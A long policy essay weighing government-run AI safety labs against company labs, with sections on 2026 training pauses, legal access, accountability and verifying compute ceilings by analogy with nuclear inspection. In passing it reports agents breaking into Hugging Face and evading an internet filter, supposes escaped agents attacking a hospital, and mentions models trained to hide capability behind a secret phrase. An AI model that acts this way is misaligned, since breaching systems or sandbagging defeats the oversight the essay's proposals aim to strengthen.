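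There is some evidence that this works. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators (Outlook India, *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*). On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes outside evaluations of their models. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, so the company had other reasons to accept more scrutiny.

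Amodei says a leading company has more influence on the others, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to stay true to its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not. He objects that a company racing toward superintelligence makes its rivals race too, while the safety standards it spreads are still far too low. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can set an example from second place, which removes much of the reason to lead.

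Other critics look at the company's incentives. In his notes, *Anthropic*, Matuschak found the 2023 document unpersuasive because it never discussed what the founders, funders and employees stood to gain by going faster. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and doubted that the industry should police itself. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a New Indian Express columnist saw a contradiction in asking the United States to slow down while widening its lead over China.

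A government lab could not easily copy this strategy, because the race to the top depends on competition for staff and customers, and a lab without products competes only for staff. The state doesn't need the strategy either, since it can require every company to adopt practices that Anthropic can only promote.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies do sometimes pause training. Altman said the breach of Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August OpenAI announced that it had halted one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. In September, after an agent got past an internet filter during another run, OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training of its most capable models until it was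 confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic reported in late August that it had suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic then delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive part of a training run, from November to January. Anthropic wanted better alignment and security first, and Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay. The company moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security teams, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Smaller experiments are continuing and will make up some of the lost time. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

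Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical newsletter writer points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The company had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in the prospectus for its share listing. The writer believes Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. He also notes that it released new product versions on September 22 and November 9. Its shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

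The delay is small in any case, because six weeks at the recent pace of Epoch AI's capability index amounts to about 1.6 points, too small a gap to separate two models reliably. Anthropic gave up more when it held back Mythos from February to June. Amodei wrote that this probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". These cases show that a company with large revenues can stop for weeks or months, on its own terms, while its older products keep earning money.

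### Incentives compared

| | Safety-focused company | Government safety lab |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Pays for research by selling models, so withholding one costs money | Lives on a public budget and loses no sales by withholding a model |
| Competitors | Loses customers and staff if it falls behind | Can stay behind, unless its government wants to match a rival state |
| Secrecy | Hides its methods but has to show what its products can do | Can classify its methods, its results and even the model |
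| Accountability | Answers to courts, regulators, investors and customers | Answers to ministers and legislators, if they can see the work |
| Power to halt others | Has only persuasion and example | Its government can halt companies at home |
| Security | Can keep most people away from the weights | Has the help of intelligence agencies but needs many scientists to handle the weights |
| How rivals see it | As a business, perhaps one that serves its government | As a possible military program |

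A government lab's clearest advantage is that it can stop training without losing customers. A lab 18 months behind the frontier could spend half a year investigating one strange result without pressure from investors. This advantage shrinks if ministers expect the lab to keep pace with another country, or if hospitals and the armed forces come to depend on its model.

The government already has the power to halt other developers, so it doesn't need a lab that trains its own model to get it. Domestic limits might also help abroad. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that they would slow China down too, because American companies would have less capable models. But a rival could also use the time to catch up. The New Indian Express column describes a mathematical model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that includes a case where the leading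 country pauses and the one behind it sprints. In the model, this danger ends when the country behind comes to fear a catastrophe more, but cutting off its chips does not end it.

Rivals don't always separate companies from their governments. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei proposed slowing down, China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. The newspaper had some basis for its reading, since Amodei had also called for tighter controls on chip exports.

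### Access by law

Anthropic argued in a footnote that API access is not enough for interpretability or further training, and that "it's necessary to develop AI systems internally at Anthropic". This was reasonable for a company that could not make OpenAI hand over GPT-4, but a government can pass a law that makes companies open their models to it.

The American government already has similar powers over other industries. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that the government places its own employees in defense contractors' factories to check their work. Under the Defense Production Act, it can force companies to disclose what they can produce and to fill its orders first. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission is expected to compel testimony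 and documents from AI companies in an investigation it opened in 2026.

These powers may not cover frontier training. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog notes that no American statute explicitly mentions training runs or capability limits. A president who wanted to control training or capability would probably have to rely on the Defense Production Act or on an emergency powers law that the Supreme Court has recently read narrowly. A company would almost certainly sue, as Anthropic did over the Pentagon's risk designation. A new statute would be a firmer legal basis, and Amodei is now asking for one. He wants government agencies or licensed organizations to test models, and a regulator to have the power to ban the release of dangerous ones.

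A LessWrong writer, in *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, proposes four elements for such a law:

- a safety standard that developers have to meet
- an independent audit before release
- the authority to block a model that fails
- a duty to report incidents after release

Audits of this kind would let a regulator decide whether to allow a release, but to do research, scientists would also need a legal right to the weights, the copies saved during training and the training data, and to ask the company to repeat part of a training run with something changed. They could work inside the company's own data center, so that there would be no extra copy of the weights for spies to steal.

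Such a law would cost far less than a training run, and the scientists would study the newest models instead of one that was nine months old. Rivals would have no additional frontier model to match. The main weakness is political, because the law works only if the government uses it, and the United States has so far preferred voluntary agreements. But a government unwilling to inspect companies against their wishes may also be unwilling to fund an independent lab without interfering in it.

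### Reasons to train a model anyway

If the state can get access by law, "we must train our own" needs some further reason. Supporters have offered three.

Anthropic wanted to know whether a model that plays a deceptive character is repeating something close to its training text, or whether deception has become part of how it behaves. To find out, researchers need the full training data so they can trace the model's behavior back to it. A law could require companies to show their data, but they would resist because the data are valuable and some have led to copyright lawsuits.

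Scientists who can see a model's training data still can't control them. To test whether certain documents make a model deceptive, scientists would train one model with the documents and another without them. At the middle estimate, the two runs would cost about $500 million for a lab nine months behind the frontier and about $120 million for a lab 18 months behind. Scientists can answer many such questions with pairs of much smaller models, so the need to control the data is a stronger reason to give public scientists their own chips than to build a frontier model. It justifies a frontier run only for behavior that small models don't show, and even then the government could pay a company to do the second run.

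One argument for state training is that a government could run harmful experiments that no company would, such as Hammond's deliberately misbehaving models. Anthropic also planned such experiments in 2023, but only on models too weak to be dangerous, and wrote that it did not plan to try them on models capable of serious harm. Its reason was the danger, which would be the same in a government lab. A state would need much better containment than a company has to justify running these experiments on dangerous models.

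Even with good containment, the state would need its own full training run only to learn how behavior such as deception or hacking develops from the beginning. Otherwise, its scientists could take a company's finished model and give it further training in that behavior, at a small fraction of the cost. The need for this research therefore supports a secure public laboratory much more strongly than a public frontier model.

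**Independence from foreign companies** is a reason for training that matters mainly to countries such as Britain. The British government could make access to companies' models a condition of selling AI there, and a company might comply to keep its British customers. But an American company could not legally comply if Washington forbade it.

Britain's scientists could still download open-weight models about as strong as any Britain would be likely to train. The case for independence is therefore strong only if Britain loses access to closed American models and Chinese companies also stop publishing weights. Britain could sensibly prepare for that by training staff and securing computing power, which it could use for smaller models in the meantime.

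Training models also helps people judge models that others have trained. An inspector who has never run a large training job may not know which records to request, or notice that a company has left one out. Staff would learn most of this from a mid-sized run like Switzerland's Apertus, and its data would be open to everyone.

### Are states more accountable?

Supporters of public ownership say that voters can control a government lab, whereas a company answers to its owners. Brundage would not trust the most dangerous AI to a company that makes decisions based on profit or to a government that pursues its national interest. He wants an international project accountable to all of humanity instead. The American government's program for testing models shows why he might doubt governments.

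In June 2026 President Trump asked AI companies to let the government examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. By early August the White House had finished the framework for the tests, which measure hacking ability (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Officials would not reveal what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The document was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say which companies took part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra because Altman mentioned it.

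Some secrecy is reasonable for tests of hacking skills, but that does not explain why the government would hide the names of participating companies. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to release the framework, arguing that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Congress was still able to ask why the American testing center had stopped publishing.

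Public bodies can be much more open than Washington has been. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* contrasts the center with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. Britain's AISI publishes many of its evaluations. The secrecy in Washington is therefore evidence about one administration and one program, and perhaps about what happens when no law requires publication.

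Companies also choose what to disclose. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission that, although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". His remedy is to let outside evaluators work inside the company. A listed company also faces lawsuits if it misleads investors, and its customers can test its products. A classified government model would have neither check. If a state wants its lab to be more accountable than a company, it has to give outsiders access by law, which it could also require of companies.

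### Bostrom's comparison

Bostrom compares government-led and private development at the larger scale of a project to build AGI. In his "open global investment" model, one or more companies build AGI under government rules, and people, funds and governments around the world can buy shares. The host government promises not to seize the companies, but it can still block a dangerous product, stop work on more advanced models or vet technical staff. In June 2025, Bostrom thought the industry was already fairly close to this arrangement. Anthropic's Nasdaq listing in November 2026, which raised $81.3 billion, brought it a little closer.

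Bostrom questions the assumption that a government project would represent more people. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's population, so an American national project would give everyone else no say. He measures this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If 4.2% of people share a project equally and the rest have nothing, the coefficient is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for worldwide share ownership is between 0.90 and 0.92, which is slightly less unequal.

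The comparison favors companies more than it should, because votes in a company may be even less equal than shares. Bostrom's example includes founder shares with 1,000 votes each. If founders held 1% of the shares and everyone else held ordinary shares with one vote each, the founders would have 91% of the votes (1,000 of every 1,099). Bostrom meant the numbers as an illustration and hoped that votes would be widely spread. Citizens of a democracy each have one vote, but if a project is secret, they may not know what they are voting about. Bostrom points out that only a handful of members of Congress knew of the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president.

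Bostrom also expects rivals to feel less need to compete with a company whose shares they can own. He admits that owning shares would not currently persuade them to give up their own projects, and that a host government might restrict what foreigners could buy from the company. He thinks an international project modeled on CERN might be fairer, but doubts it could move as fast as a company or keep secrets with staff from nearly 200 countries. It would also leave rival projects in place unless governments agreed to ban them.

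Much of this concerns who would share the profits and power of AGI, and a government lab that trailed the companies and sold nothing would have little of either to share. His argument about checks on power applies more directly to such a lab. When a company builds the model and the government regulates it, each can refuse the other, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon asked for fewer limits on Claude. A government that trained its own model would lose this check because it would be both developer and regulator.

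## Can openness and declared limits reassure rivals?

A government that both builds and regulates a model has no independent domestic body to vouch for it, so rivals will want evidence they can judge for themselves. The government could limit what the lab does, let foreigners into the lab, or share ownership of it with other states. Rivals have reason to trust these measures only if the same measures would seriously hinder a weapons program posing as a safety lab.

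### What makes a reassurance credible

On December 1, 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). He may well have been sincere, but a government that was trying to strangle China would say the same thing. Economists call such a statement cheap talk. A costly signal, by contrast, is an action that only an honest government would be willing to take.

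Suppose that being believed is worth $1 billion to a government, because its rivals will then leave their own programs as they are. The government offers to keep its lab 18 months behind the frontier. A real safety lab might lose research worth $200 million. A disguised weapons program might lose $3 billion, since rivals could already match anything it built. Only the honest government gains from the offer. The numbers are invented, but the general condition is

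cost to a safety lab < value of being believed < cost to a weapons program

A limit on one lab does little to reassure rivals if the government can move its weapons program elsewhere. If a dishonest government could build a second, secret site for $500 million, holding the first lab back would cost it only that much, and the deception would be worthwhile. The American military would not even need a second site, because it already gets frontier models from companies. China would therefore learn very little about American military power from a limit on an American lab. It would learn more from the same limit on a British lab, because Britain has fewer alternatives.

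| Measure | What it would show | What it could hide | Could a weapons program copy it cheaply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on training compute | The largest model the lab could train from scratch | Better training methods, work at other sites | No, if somebody checks |
| Fixed lag behind the frontier | The lab is not seeking a general lead | Special skills, such as hacking | Yes, if it needs only one skill |
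| Ban on deployment | No ministry openly uses the model | A copy on a military computer | Yes |
| Published research | The quality of the published work | Everything else | Yes |
| Foreign scientists on site | Daily work in the rooms they can enter | Closed rooms, other sites | Partly |
| Outside inspectors | Whether the lab's records match its equipment | Undeclared sites | No, at the inspected site |
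| Joint ownership | Plans and budgets, to the co-owners | Much of the work, from everybody else | Not if a rival is a co-owner |

A rival would have trouble checking a fixed lag by testing the model. Researchers have trained models that do badly on a test unless the prompt contains a secret phrase, so a lab could make a strong model look weak. A ban on deployment is even harder to check, because a foreign government couldn't see the weights being copied. Publications are weak evidence too, since the Soviet Biopreparat institutes published scientific papers while they worked on biological weapons.

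Foreign scientists can learn much more if they bring instruments. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismometers near the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. The seismometers allowed American scientists to detect explosions without learning how Soviet bombs worked. A visiting AI researcher with no instruments would depend on what colleagues chose to tell her.

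Joint ownership gives outsiders the most information, but its record is mixed. In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to enrich uranium together, through a company now called Urenco. The arrangement reassured the partners because each could see what the others were doing with a technology that can also make bomb material. This mattered because many Europeans feared a German bomb. But Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home in the mid-1970s and used them in Pakistan's weapons program.

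Rivals' reactions also depend on who the partners are. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlined a frontier project that the United States would lead with its allies and private companies. Belfield argued that it could be more legitimate and less threatening than a purely national one. But his plan leaves agreements with adversaries to its last phase, and until then China would face several rich countries working together instead of one. CERN, whose founders included neutral and communist states, would be a better model for reassuring rivals.

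### Checking a ceiling on training compute

A compute ceiling is the easiest declared limit for outsiders to check, because large training runs need thousands of specialized chips that few companies can make. Belfield points out that each type of equipment on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. He warns that his approach would be much less useful if extra computing power stopped producing better models, or if developers learned to train across many scattered sites.

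Suppose the lab promises never to use more than 10^25 operations on a model. A chip that can do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of its top speed, does about 1.3 × 10^22 in a year. About 800 such chips would need a full year to reach the limit, so a lab with 500 could not break its promise that year. But a lab that trains models near the limit would want more chips for its experiments. With 10,000 it could reach the limit in 29 days, and an inspector would have to find out what the chips were doing.

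Electricity use gives a rough measure of how much computing the lab is doing. Ten thousand chips, with their servers and cooling, draw about 14 megawatts, roughly as much as 10,000 American homes. A meter shows whether the chips are busy, and large training runs produce a recognizable pattern in power use because thousands of chips work in step. The lab could disguise the pattern by running meaningless calculations at the same time. It could also replace its chips with more efficient ones and do far more computing on the same power.

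Belfield describes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not reply in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the calculation. If a lab had secretly diverted 10% of its chips, 50 challenges would miss all of them about 0.5% of the time. If it had diverted 1%, they would miss them 61% of the time, and the auditor would need about 300 challenges to reduce that to 5%. The method works best on chips that are supposed to be idle, and a working lab would have few of those.

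Training records can show what the busy chips were doing. The lab would save a copy of the model at regular intervals, and the inspector would pick some intervals at random, repeat the calculations and check that they led from one copy to the next. If the lab had faked a fifth of 1,000 intervals, an inspector who repeated ten, using 1% of the original run's computation, would catch it about 89% of the time. Chips introduce small rounding differences, so the inspector has to accept slightly different results, which leaves some room for cheating.

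| Check | What it would tell an inspector | State of the method in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power supply | The rough size of a data center | Intelligence agencies and private researchers use it |
| Registry of chips | Who holds each chip, and where | A proposal, though manufacturers have sales records |
| Power meters inside the site | Whether chips are busy, and perhaps with what | Meters are ordinary, but identifying the work is experimental |
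| Timed challenges | Whether a sample of chips is idle | A proposal |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether a declared run happened as described | Researchers have tried it on small models |

No international body inspects training runs today. In 2026 IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended that the American testing center and industry form a consortium to develop verification technology. The consortium would organize hardware test sites and arrange the construction of a data center that outsiders could fully verify. IFP also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring foreign computing power without the other country's help. Nearly all of this is still research and prototyping, so a government that declared a limit now could offer visits, chip counts and electricity bills, but no tested system for checking how it had used its chips.

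Even a perfectly verified ceiling on training compute would have gaps. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, a model trained at the ceiling two years from now would be as good as one trained today with eight times the compute. The lab could also stay under the ceiling by starting from a strong open-weight model and training it further, or by using distillation. A useful ceiling would have to count the compute that went into any model the lab started from, and the lab would have to lower it as methods improved.

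### Declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have relied on declarations without inspections for about 40 years. They agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year and expanded the list in 1991. Each April, a member is supposed to report:

- its laboratories with the highest level of containment
- its biodefense program, including the main sites and funding
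- unusual outbreaks of disease
- its vaccine factories
- its relevant laws
- any offensive or defensive biological program it has had since 1946

The duty to file declarations is political, and governments face no penalty for ignoring it. For most of this period, fewer than half of the members filed a declaration in a typical year, though somewhat more than half have done so in recent years. A small United Nations office collects the declarations but has no authority to check them, and each member decides whether to make its own public.

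Declarations about biological weapons persuaded few governments because false ones were easy to make. The Soviet Union filed them in the late 1980s while Biopreparat was still developing such weapons. In 1992 Russia declared the Soviet offensive program, but American and British officials considered the account incomplete. The American declarations left out three secret projects revealed in 2001. Governments can't infer much from a missing declaration either, since some health ministries have nobody to fill in the forms.

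Some members of the Biological Weapons Convention have tried to add visits by foreign experts. France invited experts to review one of its biodefense sites in 2013, and Germany did the same at a military laboratory in Munich in 2016. The hosts chose the sites, and members have never made such visits mandatory for all. Russian and Western experts had already seen in the early 1990s how much a host can conceal when it controls the visit.

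The declarations have been useful in one way. They put a government's claims in writing, so a later discovery can show that it lied, as the 2001 revelations embarrassed Washington. A government AI lab could similarly publish a yearly list of its training runs, the compute each used, and any experiments that gave a model dangerous skills. Even if rivals did not believe the list, inspectors could check it if they came later, and in the meantime a leaked document or a defector could reveal false entries.

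### What nuclear inspectors can measure

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does not have to take declarations on trust. A state reports how much uranium and plutonium it holds at each civilian site, and inspectors count and weigh items, take samples, and install seals and cameras. At the end of each period they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

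A result well above zero means there is a measurement error or somebody has taken material. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for one bomb.

In 1992 North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors took samples and found that it had separated plutonium several times, which the declaration alone would not have revealed.

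Even nuclear inspections have limits. A large plant that extracts 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with an uncertainty of 1% could be missing 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, without the accounts proving it, so inspectors also use cameras and continuous monitoring. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq passed inspections of its declared material while it secretly worked on enrichment, partly in other buildings at the same complex. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but states can choose whether to sign it.

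An AI lab could keep accounts of chip time in much the same way. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. Suppose the lab's records show 4 million used for experiments, 2 million for a declared training run and 1 million idle or under repair. The missing 200,000 would be enough for about 3 × 10^23 operations, or 3% of a 10^25 ceiling. The same gap every month would add up to about a third of the ceiling in a year. An inspector could therefore set a threshold for missing chip time, as the IAEA does for plutonium.

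The analogy with plutonium accounting is weaker after training. Plutonium sent to a bomb factory is missing from the store, but a government can copy a model's weights a hundred times without changing the accounts. Chip time also leaves no residue to sample, so an inspector must rely on the lab's own records to tell an experiment from part of a hidden training run. Accounts of chip time are good evidence of what the lab could not have trained, but almost no evidence of who is using the model.

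### Letting inspectors in without giving the model away

The lab has to keep foreign spies away from its weights, and it would suspect a rival's inspectors of spying. An inspector with enough access to satisfy her own government might also be able to help that government copy the model.

Much of the conflict disappears if inspectors check the chips rather than the model. They can count chips, read meters and send timed challenges without learning anything about the weights. Checking training records requires more access, because someone has to repeat parts of the run using saved copies of the model. That could happen inside the lab, on computers that have no outside connection and report only whether the results match.

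Nuclear experts have similarly worked on how an inspector can confirm that a container holds a warhead without learning its design. Starting in 2007, Britain and Norway jointly developed a device that measures radiation from a container and shows only a pass or a fail. The host country worries that such a device might record secrets, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it. One remedy is for both sides to build several identical devices together, then pick one at random to use and another to take apart.

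The lab could also give inspectors a hash of each saved copy of the model, a short code that changes if even one number in the file changes. The inspectors would learn nothing useful about the weights, but the lab could not later substitute a different copy without being detected. The hash would not prove that the file was a genuine model, so inspectors would still need to repeat some of the training.

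Another design would divide the lab. Foreign scientists would work in an open building on models anyone can already download, while newer models would stay in a closed one. This is easy to arrange today and protects the newer models' weights well. But it has the same weakness as the visits to Russia in 1993 and 1994, in that visitors could not see what was happening next door. Chip counts and power meters would have to cover both buildings for the open one to reassure rivals.

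### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have started to talk about AI risks, but so far not about inspecting each other. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to a September 24 statement by China's commerce ministry, they held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ mainly in Washington's use of the term "super intelligence" for the technology.

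*ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (InfoCom, 2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date for the US-China channel for AI incidents and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need a system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. He thought the channel would likely be used if an AI agent broke into computers in either country.

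A channel like that could matter a great deal to a government lab. If a company's agents escape and attack a Chinese hospital, Beijing can consider that it was an accident. If the agents came from a government lab, the incident would look much more like an attack by the state, and a prompt warning could prevent retaliation. The warning would not show whether the lab was a weapons program.

In a speech on November 10, Bessent added two aims. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to keep human judgment in command. Later that month, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed November 27 for the next round. The aims Bessent listed do not include verification or government-run laboratories.

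Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen in mid-November shows how far the two sides are from verification. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks mentions this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also spoke of minimal safeguards, but when reporters asked what those would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

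Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He argued that China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. He still saw some value in the talks as a confidence-building measure. IFP wants Washington to go further and use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China. The two militaries already discuss narrower dangers, including unsafe encounters at sea and in the air, and the Korea Times reports that they have made slow progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents.

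### Inspectors before a shared laboratory

Some critics of a "CERN for AI" argue that before considering a shared laboratory, governments should agree on red lines that no developer may cross and create an inspectorate to enforce them. They think the main obstacles to AI safety are weak enforcement and a lack of political will, which more research would not fix. Unless governments first restrain the companies, a shared laboratory would be one more developer trying to catch up. An inspectorate could examine models built by companies or by states, and rivals would not have to match it because it would not train models itself.

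Belfield's plan would build international oversight in stages. Governments would first require companies to report large training runs and submit to audits. An International AI Agency would grow out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes. It would start with joint evaluations and only later monitor compliance and try out inspections. To encourage states to join, exporters would sell the best chips only to countries whose rules the agency had certified. Belfield expects this to take years or decades.

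The incentive to join an inspectorate may not last long. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it is allowed to buy, because it is trying to build its own. He thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind, but an inspectorate that depends on access to American chips loses leverage over China as that gap closes. The United States may not want an inspectorate either. Trump has said that his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

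The history of nuclear inspection supports starting early, though it does not quite fit the critics' order. The IAEA opened in 1957, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave it most of its inspection work, did not take effect until 1970. In between, the agency wrote its first rules and practiced on a few reactors. In 1964 the United States volunteered a commercial power reactor at Rowe, Massachusetts, for inspection, although it already had nuclear weapons and was not obliged to accept inspectors.

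A government safety lab could serve the same purpose for AI. A lab well behind the frontier has few secrets a rival needs, so its government could let foreign inspectors count its chips, read its meters and repeat parts of its training runs while inspection methods are still crude. In Britain, where no other domestic developer is training frontier models, inspecting the lab would tell a rival most of what it wanted to know about British training. An American lab would be a useful place to practice, but inspecting it would tell China no more about the companies' models than inspecting the Rowe reactor told the Soviet Union about American warheads.
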